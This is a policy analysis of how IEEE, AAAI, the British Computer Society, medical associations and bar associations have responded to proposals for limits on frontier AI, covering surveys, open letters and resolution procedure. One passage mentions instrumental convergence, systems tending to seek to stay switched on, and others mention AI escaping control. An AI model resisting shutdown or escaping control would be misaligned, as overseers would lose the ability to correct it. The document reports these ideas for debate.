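The IEEE already has a possible template for limits on frontier AI development. In August 2023, IEEE-USA published a paper proposing IEEE 1012, the IEEE's standard for checking systems, software and hardware, as a model for regulating AI. The standard sorts systems into four levels by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is, and requires more checking at higher levels. Regulators could put the largest training runs at the top level. The weakness is that engineers cannot estimate the likelihood of failure for a model more capable than any before it, as they can from long experience with a pump or a railway signal.

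### What a standard cannot do alone

IEEE standards are voluntary. IEEE-USA's 2023 statement calls standards "soft law", which governments cannot directly enforce, and recommends regulation where enforcement matters. A company that fails a test in a standard breaks no rule unless a statute, regulation or contract requires it to pass. Congress could refer to the standard in a law on frontier models, a government department could require it when buying AI, or the companies could write it into an agreement among themselves, if antitrust law allowed that.

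The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on technical standards, because companies that follow the officially recognised ones are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that this risks moving regulatory power to private actors. The objection would be stronger for a cap, because the score at which development must stop depends on how much risk the public will accept. Engineers can decide how to calculate the score, but they have no mandate to set that limit by ballot.

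The other problem is time. IEEE 7000 took about five years from the start of the project to publication, and a measure of frontier capability could be out of date in much less time than that. A government that needed a test quickly would probably have to write a provisional one itself and let a working group improve it later.

### Members who work for AI and chip companies

In its July 2023 letter to the White House, IEEE-USA described its members' jobs in AI-related industries as the source of its expertise. This is fair, since few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model, but many of the people who would write a standard or review a position therefore work for firms that would lose money under a limit. Chip companies would lose money too, because a cap on training would reduce demand for chips, and many IEEE members make their living from chips. The IEEE's working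 group on AI hardware aims to make AI infrastructure more scalable, efficient and secure.

The balance rule stops company employees from outvoting everyone else in a ballot. It has less effect on drafting, where the most influential people tend to be those whose employers pay them to attend for years. They could write a measure that their own models pass, or draft it slowly. But the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that employees may not all vote as their managers would like. A working group on measuring capability would also suit employees, because it would use their technical knowledge without requiring them to call for a halt.

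### The dispute over Huawei's employees

In 2019 the IEEE's leaders came under pressure from both US export restrictions and their own members within two weeks. On 16 May the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. On 22 May the IEEE issued a statement barring Huawei employees from serving as editors or peer reviewers for its journals. The employees kept their IEEE memberships and votes, and Asian Scientist's *IEEE Bans Huawei-Affiliated Academics From Its Peer Review Process* (2019) reported that they could still submit proposals at standards meetings.

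The IEEE imposed the restriction for legal reasons. It is a New York corporation, and IEEE (2019) explained that the export rules can apply even to an email or a conversation, and that violations can lead to fines or prison. Members had no vote on the restriction. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Scholars Protest as Trade Tensions Spill Into Academia* (2019), even the president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, said he did not know how the decision had been made and that it violated the "fundamental values of the academic community".

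The protest began about a week after the statement, when screenshots of emails to journal editors appeared online. On 29 May Zhang Haixia, a nanotechnology scientist at Peking University, announced that she was leaving her IEEE editorial boards. The next day the China Computer Federation suspended its work with the IEEE Communications Society. It urged its more than 50,000 members not to submit papers to the society's journals and conferences or review for them, according to the South China Morning Post's *China computer research body cuts ties with IEEE in protest*. This threatened the IEEE's supply of papers and reviewers as well as its reputation.

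On 2 June the IEEE lifted the restriction, saying the Commerce Department had clarified that export controls did not apply to the IEEE's publishing. Zhang said the next day that she would rejoin. Ten Chinese professional societies also issued a joint letter of protest on 2 June, but it probably came too late to affect the decision.

The law clearly caused the restriction, and the government's clarification made it safe for the IEEE to end it. The protest's effect is harder to establish because the IEEE gave only the legal explanation. But the restriction had stood for a week without public controversy and ended within four days of Zhang's announcement, so the protest may well have made the IEEE's leaders press for an answer or act on it faster.

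If the United States put a cap on frontier training into law, the IEEE would presumably comply within days, whatever its members thought. A voluntary position would have no legal force, and members abroad could resist it as they did in 2019. Chinese members in particular might see a call for limits from an American corporation as an attempt to hold their country back, so the directors would be safer with a text that applied to every country and that Chinese engineers had helped draft.

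## Societies closest to AI research: AAAI and the British Computer Society

Nearly all members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) work on AI, unlike most IEEE members. The association dates from 1979, has a little over 4,000 members and runs one of the field's large annual conferences. A campaign for limits on AI could sensibly start with AAAI if knowing the technology well led people to support them. Since 2008, AAAI's presidents have addressed the future of AI through two expert panels and an open letter, none of which included a call for a halt.

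The British Computer Society, now called BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is broader than AAAI, with roughly 70,000 IT professionals as members and a specialist group on AI. In 2023 it took an official position against a pause, which AAAI has not done.

### The panel of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. Its terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, let the panel consider whether the field needed guidelines for research. The panel met at Asilomar in California, and the organisers modelled the meeting on the one in 1975 where biologists restrained their own work on recombinant DNA because of its hazards.

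In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel also suggested telling the public why such outcomes were unlikely. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, that the panellists wanted careful study but felt no urgency, and that they found the warnings, which came from outside AI, alarmist.

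Selman wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Since opinion in the field shifted quickly when the systems improved, later surveys of AI researchers may also become outdated quickly.

### Two letters in the spring of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. About two weeks later, 19 past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI published a letter offering "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". They praised AI's uses in cancer screening and protein science and acknowledged errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, but did not mention extinction or a pause.

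The presidents asked governments to fund university research on large models, encourage risk assessment and "insightfully regulate applications". They wanted companies to give academics access to their models and to be open about their safety work. Most of these requests fall on the second step of endorsement, principles for developers, but regulating applications would fall on the third.

The letter did not commit the association. Under the signatures, AAAI printed a notice that the views were the signatories' own and not necessarily those of their institutions. Only three of the 19 gave a company as their employer (IBM, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase), so business interests alone are unlikely to explain the letter's mild tone. The presidents may have disagreed about a pause and written a letter that all of them could sign. Selman signed both letters, which do not contradict each other.

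### What the 2025 survey asked and found

Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president until 2025, chose 24 experienced researchers for a second panel, which worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. They covered 17 topics, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. AAAI (2025) describes the findings as the panellists' own opinions, so the report, like the letter, is not a position of the association.

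The panel also surveyed the AAAI community, and 475 people responded. About 67 percent of them worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, a fifth in Asia and slightly fewer in Europe.

The question closest to a conditional halt was whether to stop research aimed at AGI until people could fully control the resulting systems. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70 percent opposed this, yet 82 percent thought that AGI should be under public control if private companies built it. In another answer, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while the other 23 percent preferred direct pursuit.

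Some 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84 percent thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

On ethics and safety, 75 percent of respondents named misinformation as a pressing problem and 59 percent named privacy. Asked how to make AI safer, 74 percent chose education, 72 percent technical research and 61 percent regulation. Fifty-six percent wanted researchers who study present harms to coordinate better with those who study long-term risks.

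A motion in AAAI for enforceable duties on developers would therefore have had a reasonable chance in early 2025, while a motion for a halt would probably have failed. However, the wording of the question may have understated support for a halt. Full control is a very demanding condition, and someone who rejects it might still accept a cap that rises as safeguards improve. According to RTInsights, the majority against a halt also included people who thought nobody could enforce one. Unlike people who oppose a halt in principle, they might change their minds if governments found a way to check compliance.

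### What a self-selected sample can show

The 475 respondents were not a random sample, and they chose which topics to answer. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI, and AAAI's report warns about self-selection in that section. Nearly all the percentages in the ethics and safety chapter match whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that about 160 people, a third of the total, answered it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents the 76 percent who doubted scaling as a share of all 475 respondents. If the questions on AGI were optional too, fewer people doubted scaling than the article implies.

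Suppose that 160 people answered the question about a halt and 48 of them, or 30 percent, favoured one. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. In a self-selected sample, the views of the roughly 3,840 members who did not answer are a larger source of uncertainty. If 51 percent of those members favoured a halt, the whole membership would be evenly split, but the survey would still show 30 percent in favour.

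Those who answered and those who did not are unlikely to differ that much, since people worried about AGI had at least as much reason to respond as anyone else. The survey is decent evidence that most AAAI members opposed a halt in early 2025, but poor evidence of how large the majority was. AAAI also has deep roots in symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and logic, and people who have spent their careers on it may be more inclined to doubt neural networks than researchers elsewhere.

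### Later and larger surveys

AAAI does not appear to have repeated the survey. In December 2025, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) carried a video discussion of AGI between Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Holger Hoos, moderated by Rossi. Members did not vote as part of the discussion. Russell had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* seven weeks earlier.

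Other surveys have reached more researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, although most wanted more work on reducing risks. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April 2025 on another survey of AI researchers, in which about 40 percent said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent said that it should. Opposing the fastest possible development is a much weaker position than supporting a halt, but these figures suggest that a moderate statement on pace could get more support than AAAI's 30 percent.

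All of these answers predate 2026. Grace and colleagues collected theirs in late 2023, and AAAI's respondents were judging models that got more than half of the questions wrong on a test of simple facts at the end of 2024. The models of December 2026 are far more capable. Members who opposed a halt because AGI seemed remote now have more reason to reconsider than those who thought a halt unenforceable. A new survey that asked people why they opposed a halt would be more useful to a campaign than one that only counted them again.

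### The British Computer Society's letter

On 7 June 2023, the British Computer Society began inviting signatures for an open letter, *The future of AI*. Eight days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The society's letter had 1,374 signatures by 14 July, and the society released it on 18 July.

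The letter says that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and will do great good if people choose well when they develop and use it. It calls for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulators, with Britain in the lead.

According to the first sentence, a good result depends on the right decisions. The wrong ones could therefore produce a bad result, and the letter gives no reason why that should stop short of catastrophe. Rashik Parmar, then the society's chief executive, said the letter showed that "the tech community" did not believe in a nightmare ending. But it showed only that 1,374 people agreed with a text that BCS had written. Even if all of them were members, they would be about two percent of the society, and the form had no option for people who disagreed.

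The signatories included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford; Austin Tate, an emeritus professor of AI at Edinburgh; and the head of the think tank Demos. None of those named in the society's announcement ran a company that builds frontier models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Readers of the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* could easily have assumed that the two groups were equally qualified to judge what frontier AI might do.

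Smith and De Silva set out the society's case against a pause in *Helping AI grow up without pressing 'pause'*, a paper by its Fellows Technical Advisory Group. They argue that a pause would not work in practice and would delay research useful against disease and climate change. They also call it "asymmetric", because some governments and organisations would ignore it and bad actors would gain an advantage. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause by a few laboratories, but a weaker one to an agreement between the leading AI powers that provided for inspections, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. The paper's arguments do not bear on whether AI could be an existential threat, yet the society's public message joined the two issues.

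BCS presents both claims as its own beliefs, although there is no sign that its members voted on them. It says regulation should govern the use of AI and not the technology itself, which almost by definition rules out a cap on capability.

Since then the society has mostly talked about the people who build AI. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, argued at a Scottish software conference in September 2026 that professionalising the AI industry would help give the public confidence that AI is safe (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The society does not appear to have withdrawn its 2023 sentence about existential threats.

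Licensing AI developers, the society's preferred remedy, could make a limit easier to enforce. Parmar wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI, and BCS's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* links to a newspaper report on the view that developers should need a licence. If Britain made such a licence compulsory, a developer who worked on a forbidden model could lose the right to practise. A British licence would cover some frontier work because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though the company could move that work abroad.

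### Why expertise does not make endorsement easier

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that people may fail to control. Of those surveyed, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to want the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they read more, or perhaps they found the subject unconvincing and stopped reading. If the first explanation is right, campaigners inside a society could raise concern by teaching members about these ideas.

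The field's history also makes its members wary of speculating about the future, which a motion about superintelligence requires them to do. In the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's 2025 report, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell recall that AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and that the survivors learned not to speculate. They add that AI research has rarely had to pass an ethics review, so most AI researchers, unlike medical researchers, are not used to seeking permission before an experiment.

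Many members also work for AI companies or depend on them. Of the three outside contributors to the AGI chapter, Peter Norvig worked at Google and Besmira Nushi at Microsoft Research, while the third, Bengio, had signed the pause letter. Academics depend on these companies too, because only companies can afford to build the leading models. In their 2023 letter, the presidents asked the companies for access, and Conitzer and Russell wondered whether partnerships with industry would create too large a conflict of interest. Still, employees' opinions do not always follow their employers' interests. In the survey that Tech Brew reported, 25 percent of industry researchers thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, against 20 percent of the British public, a small gap given how much money the question is worth to their employers.

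The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely. Many of those scientists would be AAAI members. Their current disagreement makes it hard for AAAI to ask for such a prohibition, but it would also keep one in force if governments enacted it.

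## Medical associations: patient safety first, and one call for a moratorium

Some doctors called for a halt while AI researchers were still debating one. On 9 May 2023, about seven weeks after the *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter, BMJ Global Health published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, by Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, five doctors and public health experts. They described three ways people could damage health by misusing existing kinds of AI, and a further danger from a kind that did not yet exist. They called for a moratorium only in response to this last danger.

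### The article of May 2023

The first group of threats is control and manipulation. AI can sort vast collections of personal data fast enough to aim political messages at individuals and watch whole populations. According to the paper, such methods helped subvert elections in Kenya, the United States and France between 2013 and 2017, and at least 75 countries besides China were expanding AI surveillance. The second is weapons that find, select and attack people without human supervision. Manufacturers could produce these cheaply and mount them on small drones, which would allow killing "at an industrial scale". The third is job loss. The paper cites estimates of tens to hundreds of millions of jobs lost over the coming decade, and notes that unemployment is associated with worse health and that the gains from automation have mostly gone to the owners of capital.

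The medical evidence for these threats is uneven. The link between unemployment and illness is well established, but the claim about elections is weaker. Researchers have found it hard to show that targeted messages change many votes, and any harm to health from a subverted election would be indirect.

The paper also argues that artificial general intelligence that improves itself might harm or subjugate people, deliberately or not, especially once it was connected to vehicles, robots and weapons. It supports a moratorium on developing such systems and a ban on certain types and uses of AI. It asks health professionals to campaign for safe AI on the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against a grave harm before anyone has proved it will happen.

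BMJ Group's press release, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, reported that the authors wanted a moratorium on "AI research" until the technology was properly regulated, which was broader than the article's request. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* correctly reported the narrower request, a halt to self-improving general AI. The difference matters to doctors because the narrower halt would leave almost all research on medical AI alone, while a halt to AI research would stop it.

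The condition for lifting the moratorium is also weaker than the scientific consensus that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires. If regulation is enough to end the moratorium, a government could do so by passing a law, even if nobody yet knew how to control the system. The article's concern with self-improving AI, however, has become more relevant. Self-improving AI was a theoretical idea in 2023, but by July 2026 the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were treating it as a near prospect.

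BMJ Group labelled the article "Analysis; Opinion" and noted that outside experts had reviewed it for publication. No association voted on it. The British Medical Association owns BMJ Group, but the journal's editors choose what to print. Two of the article's authors, Ruth Mitchell and Carlos Umaña, were board chair and co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, but they did not write on the federation's behalf.

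### What the associations have adopted

Medical associations' official AI policies focus on patients. The World Medical Association (WMA), to which national medical associations belong, adopted its statement on AI at its General Assembly in Porto in October 2025. WMA (2025) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for AI that supports a physician's judgment and does not replace it. Its main rule, "physician-in-the-loop", requires a licensed physician to review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. However, the preamble allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently if a human remains accountable.

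The association also wants developers to test systems in real conditions before wide adoption and hospitals to monitor them afterwards, because a system can become less accurate when used on patients unlike those in its training data. It says patients should be able, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment. It says that employers should not use data about doctors' keystrokes or prescribing to punish them, and that legal liability should extend to AI developers as well as to physicians and hospitals.

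Most of this is guidance for members and principles for developers, which are the first two steps of endorsement, but the demand for legal liability belongs to the third. The statement comes closest to frontier AI in its appendix, which defines foundation models as broad models that underlie many healthcare applications and therefore need continuing oversight within medicine. It does not address how capable such models may become or who may train them.

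The AMA has moved further towards enforceable duties. On 9 June 2026 its House of Delegates told the association's leaders to seek legislation and regulation on AI tools in medicine. According to Awesome Capital's news story *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), the tools would have to work at the direction of the treating physician and have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. The delegates also opposed letting health insurers use autonomous or semi-autonomous AI to replace physician review in coverage decisions, according to Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

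The AMA followed this with several documents. In August it published a framework on the physician's role, written with the Digital Medicine Society. In October it published another on agentic AI. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA* that the main idea of the October framework is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Other documents covered liability for clinical AI and how the Food and Drug Administration should oversee generative AI. In November the association announced a policy on licensing, and the title of AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers the question with "Not AI". The AMA presented its advice on liability and the Food and Drug Administration as a way to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation, so it expects the technology to advance.

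On 1 October 2026 six of the largest physicians' organisations, the AMA and the national societies of family physicians, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists and surgeons, also made a joint public statement on AI. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) confines the subject to healthcare in its title. The limited scope is more striking because the statement came straight after the September in which American policymakers argued over slowing AI.

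Some physicians think the associations' position will not last. In August Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and co-authors argued in JAMA, the AMA's own journal, that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatment. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030, and warn that keeping a human in the loop could make results worse. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, as Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Both sides are debating who should treat patients, and neither addresses whether companies should build more capable models, although the JAMA article's forecast depends on companies doing so.

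### Medical bodies and AI development itself

IPPNW has come closest to that question. In July 2026 it and an assembly of Nobel laureates initiated a meeting on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence. The participants' declaration, reproduced in The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls on governments and companies to enable a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared verification and evaluations. It adds that nobody should begin fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless there are means to monitor and halt it. This second demand is a conditional halt, the fourth step, and has almost the same target as the 2023 article. The signers included Denis Mukwege, a Congolese gynaecologist and Nobel laureate.

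IPPNW's own demands are much narrower. Its press release *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) quoted the declaration's passage on eliminating nuclear weapons but left out the slowdown. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, put the slowdown in its headline, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. On its page about AI, IPPNW makes two requests of decision makers: that the nine nuclear-armed states keep AI out of the systems that command their weapons, and that nobody treat nuclear power as the answer to AI's demand for energy.

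Mitchell's comment in the press release suggests a reason. She said that AI was already being merged with nuclear weapons systems and that this could not be reversed, so "we must eliminate nuclear weapons." If AI's advance is inevitable, the remedy has to target the weapons. By contrast, the article she had co-written three years earlier assumed that governments could still stop one kind of AI. A federation founded to abolish nuclear weapons may also find it easier to agree on demands that serve that purpose. Members could propose broader demands through its working group on AI and the nuclear threat, which was formed at the federation's congress in Nagasaki in October 2025.

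No public health association appears to have called for limits on frontier development either, though individuals in the field have written about the danger. *Global health in the age of AI* (Faerron Guzmán, 2024) argued that existential risks oblige the global health community to take part in AI's development and governance, but it proposed collaboration and attention to equity rather than a halt. Richard Armitage, a general practitioner in Nottingham, complained in *Artificial general intelligence* (2025) that health professionals had given "almost no regard" to the threat from artificial general intelligence. His complaint fits the record, since nobody seems to have proposed a limit for medical associations to consider, whereas the British Computer Society considered a pause and rejected it.

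### How a resolution travels through the AMA

The AMA can do so through its House of Delegates, which meets every June and November and has about 700 voting members. Roughly half come from state medical associations and most of the rest from national specialty societies, with some seats for groups such as medical students and military doctors.

Suppose an emergency physician in Michigan wants the AMA to support a conditional halt. She first needs a sponsor, usually her state society, whose governing body would have to agree early in 2027. A specialty society or a single delegate could also sponsor the resolution. If the state society agrees, the Michigan delegation would send the resolution to the AMA, which has recently set its deadline about six weeks before a meeting, or late April for a June meeting. The House of Delegates will discuss a late resolution only if two thirds of the delegates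 voting consent.

A resolution opens with "whereas" clauses, which give reasons, and ends with "resolved" clauses, the only part that becomes policy. Each resolved clause carries a label. In the Michigan State Medical Society's *AMA 2025 Interim Meeting Update*, for example, one is a "Directive to Take Action" and another only reaffirms existing policy. A campaigner would want both a clause that states new policy, which gives the AMA's lobbyists a position to cite if a senator asks, and a directive, which obliges the staff to act, for instance by writing to Congress.

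At the meeting, the House's presiding officers assign the resolution to a reference committee, a small group of delegates that covers one area, such as legislation or public health. The committee holds a hearing where any AMA member may speak, then recommends what the House should do with each item. The House accepts most recommendations in a single vote, but any delegate can pull out an item for separate debate. A simple majority then decides that item, which is 351 votes if all 700 delegates vote.

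The House has more choices than yes and no:

| Outcome | What it would mean for a resolution backing a conditional halt |
|---|---|
| Adopt | The text becomes AMA policy at once. |
| Adopt as amended | Delegates change the wording first, perhaps from "prohibit" to "require safety testing before". |
| Refer | The Board of Trustees or a council studies the question and reports to a later meeting, often a year on. |
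| Refer for decision | The Board settles the matter itself, without another vote of the House. |
| Reaffirm existing policy | Delegates decide that the AMA's present policy on AI already covers the subject. |
| Not adopt | The AMA takes no position, and the sponsor may try again. |

AMA delegates tend to refer hard questions for later decision, as they did in June 2024. They were considering a trustees' report on AI and two resolutions, one making "augmented intelligence" the preferred term and one on insurers' use of AI. According to MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns*, they debated intensely, could not agree and put the decision off until November. Some asked what counts as an AI-powered service. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician, doubted that doctors could tell patients about algorithms the doctors themselves did not know they were using,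 and suggested asking the companies for more transparency instead. Steven Kroft, a journal editor, wanted the report to cover fake research papers.

These were disagreements about tools that the delegates already had in their clinics. A resolution on frontier models would raise harder questions of definition that few delegates could answer from experience. If the House referred the Michigan text in June 2027, the trustees might report in June 2028, and the models would have changed by then. Uncontroversial texts move faster. AMA's *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum* reports that in November 2025 delegates adopted a policy on teaching medical students and trainees about AI at the same meeting where its sponsors introduced it.

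The AMA keeps a public table of what its House decided and what staff have done about it, so a sponsor can check after adoption whether a directive has produced anything. The AMA was still updating the June 2025 entries thirteen months later (AMA, 2026). Policies lapse after ten years unless the House renews them. The fifth step, an obligation on members not to take part in frontier work, would start with the AMA's Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs rather than the House, because the Council writes the opinions in the AMA's code of ethics.

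### Nuclear war as a medical question

The House has taken a position on a danger outside the clinic before. In December 1981 it declared that medicine had no adequate response to a nuclear war, and asked the association to inform the president, Congress and the public about the medical consequences. Doctors know what blast, burns and radiation do to a body, and they could use Physicians for Social Responsibility's count of burn beds to show that one bomb would overwhelm a city's hospitals. Because doctors could not adequately treat the casualties, preventing nuclear war became part of their job. Delegates who had no opinion on missiles, or who supported Ronald Reagan's military build-up, could vote for each of these statements. The House kept to what doctors knew, and did not tell the government how to prevent a war or require the AMA to join the Nuclear Freeze campaign.

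### Whether the argument carries over to AI

The last part of the argument applies easily to AI. If AI caused human extinction, or even a pandemic far worse than any before it, no hospital could cope, and the case for prevention would be as strong as it was in 1981. The first part is harder to apply. In 1981 doctors could describe the injuries because they had treated them in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Physicians have no comparable knowledge of how an AI system might escape control, and have to rely on AI researchers, who disagree. Skeptics could object that such forecasts rest on hypotheses nobody can verify, an objection people make even about extinction through nuclear war.

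Doctors are better placed to judge AI dangers when the harm is medical. Infectious disease specialists can estimate what a pathogen engineered with AI's help would do and how long a vaccine would take. They would not need a view on superintelligence to say that medicine could not cope with such an outbreak. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) discusses both the misuse of artificial general intelligence and the danger it poses to humanity's survival. A reference committee would find the misuse cases much easier to accept.

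Another difference is that AI helps patients and nuclear weapons do not. The AMA wants physicians to use AI, and many medical products run on the same general models that a cap would restrict. A delegate could reasonably say that a halt would lead to deaths from missed diagnoses and delayed drug discoveries. A supporter could answer that today's models would remain available, and that medicine has not yet made full use of them. But if the JAMA paper's forecast for 2030 is right, the expected improvement would save lives and a cap would delay some of it, a tradeoff that the 1981 resolution did not ask delegates to make.

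Doctors also had no financial interest in preventing nuclear war, which made them persuasive, but they have a large one in AI. In 2026 the AMA has insisted that no machine may hold a medical licence and that insurers may not replace a physician's review with software. These positions may be sound, but opponents of an AMA call for limits on frontier AI would say that doctors were protecting their incomes. The AMA could reduce this suspicion by keeping frontier AI and medical practice in separate resolutions, and by supporting a limit that would not protect physicians' current jobs.

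A group of bioethicists raised a different objection in a BMJ blog post in April 2024, arguing that talk of AI's future existential threats draws money and attention away from people who are poor or oppressed now. Federspiel and colleagues had partly answered this, since most of the threats they described were already under way. Still, those in a health audience who care most about inequality may support strict rules on surveillance and insurers but regard a motion about superintelligence as a distraction.

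Medicine does offer one argument that the nuclear precedent lacked. Doctors are used to the rule that a new treatment stays off the market until its makers show it is safe and effective, and the AMA's October framework applies the same rule to AI agents in the clinic. A conditional halt likewise puts the burden of proof on the developer. A delegate who accepts that an AI system must earn the authority to prescribe could be asked why a company should need no evidence before building a far more capable one.

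The comparison with drugs fails on the timing of the evidence. A drug trial begins with a few volunteers, and the researchers can stop it if patients fall ill. A company has to build a frontier model before anyone can test it, so testing before release, as the drug rule suggests, would come too late if the danger began inside the company. A halt on training would be closer to the rules for research on dangerous pathogens, where a laboratory must show that it can contain the organism before it starts work. Physicians who have sat on a biosafety committee would recognise the idea, but a resolution based on it would have to define containment for a computer program.

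## Bar associations: human control and legal accountability

When an AI system harms a patient, lawyers want to know whom the patient can sue, which leads them to the companies that build AI. In 2023 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest voluntary bar in the United States, adopted a resolution asking those companies to keep their systems under human control and to be accountable for the harm the systems cause. Both requests are relevant to frontier AI, although the resolution was written mostly with other systems in mind.

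### Three resolutions on AI

The ABA makes policy through its House of Delegates, which first voted on AI in August 2019. Resolution 112, drafted by the Section of Science & Technology Law, urges courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues AI raises, including bias, transparency and control over vendors. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the House added the words "in the practice of law" before passing it. The addition limited the resolution to the first step of endorsement, guidance on members' own use of AI.

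Resolution 700, from February 2022, concerns software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a hearing or reoffend, which some judges consult when deciding on bail. It urges governments not to use such tools unless the data behind them are public and the tools have been validated as free of bias. This is a conditional halt on one use of AI, much like the suspension of facial recognition that the ACM's US committee requested in 2020.

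The House adopted Resolution 604 on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It has three guidelines:

1. Developers should ensure that their AI systems are subject to human authority, oversight and control. The term covers integrators, suppliers and operators as well as the firms that build the systems.
2. People and organisations should be accountable for the harm their use of AI causes, unless they took reasonable measures to prevent it.
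3. Developers should make their systems transparent and traceable by documenting the key decisions they make about design and risk, while protecting their intellectual property.

The guidelines alone would be principles for developers, the second step. But the resolution also urges Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures to follow them in legislation, which moves the ABA to the third step, support for enforceable duties.

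### Why Resolution 604 addresses developers

Societies usually write about their members' own use of AI because they know that work and can discipline the people who do it. The report accompanying the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023) starts from how courts assign responsibility. A court can hold a person or a corporation liable but not an algorithm, which is property, so a victim would have nobody to sue if a company could blame its software.

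The guideline on traceability follows from the same concern. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable measures needs to know what its engineers knew and when, and only the developer can make that record during the work. The report suggests documenting the sources of training data, hazardous uses, security threats to the model, design trade-offs, and unintended outputs during testing. Someone investigating an accident with a frontier model would want much the same information.

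The ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force sponsored the resolution, rather than one of the committees that write ethics rules for lawyers. Lucy Thomson, a founding member who presented it, said that AI experts from across the association had spent a year on it, according to ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023). The sections on antitrust, on science and technology, and on torts and insurance co-sponsored it, as did the committee on law and national security. Industry lawyers also had a part in it, since one of the task force's two chairs worked for the defence company Northrop Grumman. The exception for reasonable measures and the protection of intellectual property are terms a developer's lawyer would ask for.

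The sponsors recorded no minority views. The Federalist Society's *ABA Adopts Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that one delegate, Al Harvey, argued that the ABA needed a policy to have "a seat at the table" when governments wrote laws on AI. Delegates with no firm opinion about AI could accept that argument, and it would apply equally to a resolution on frontier models.

### How far accountability reaches

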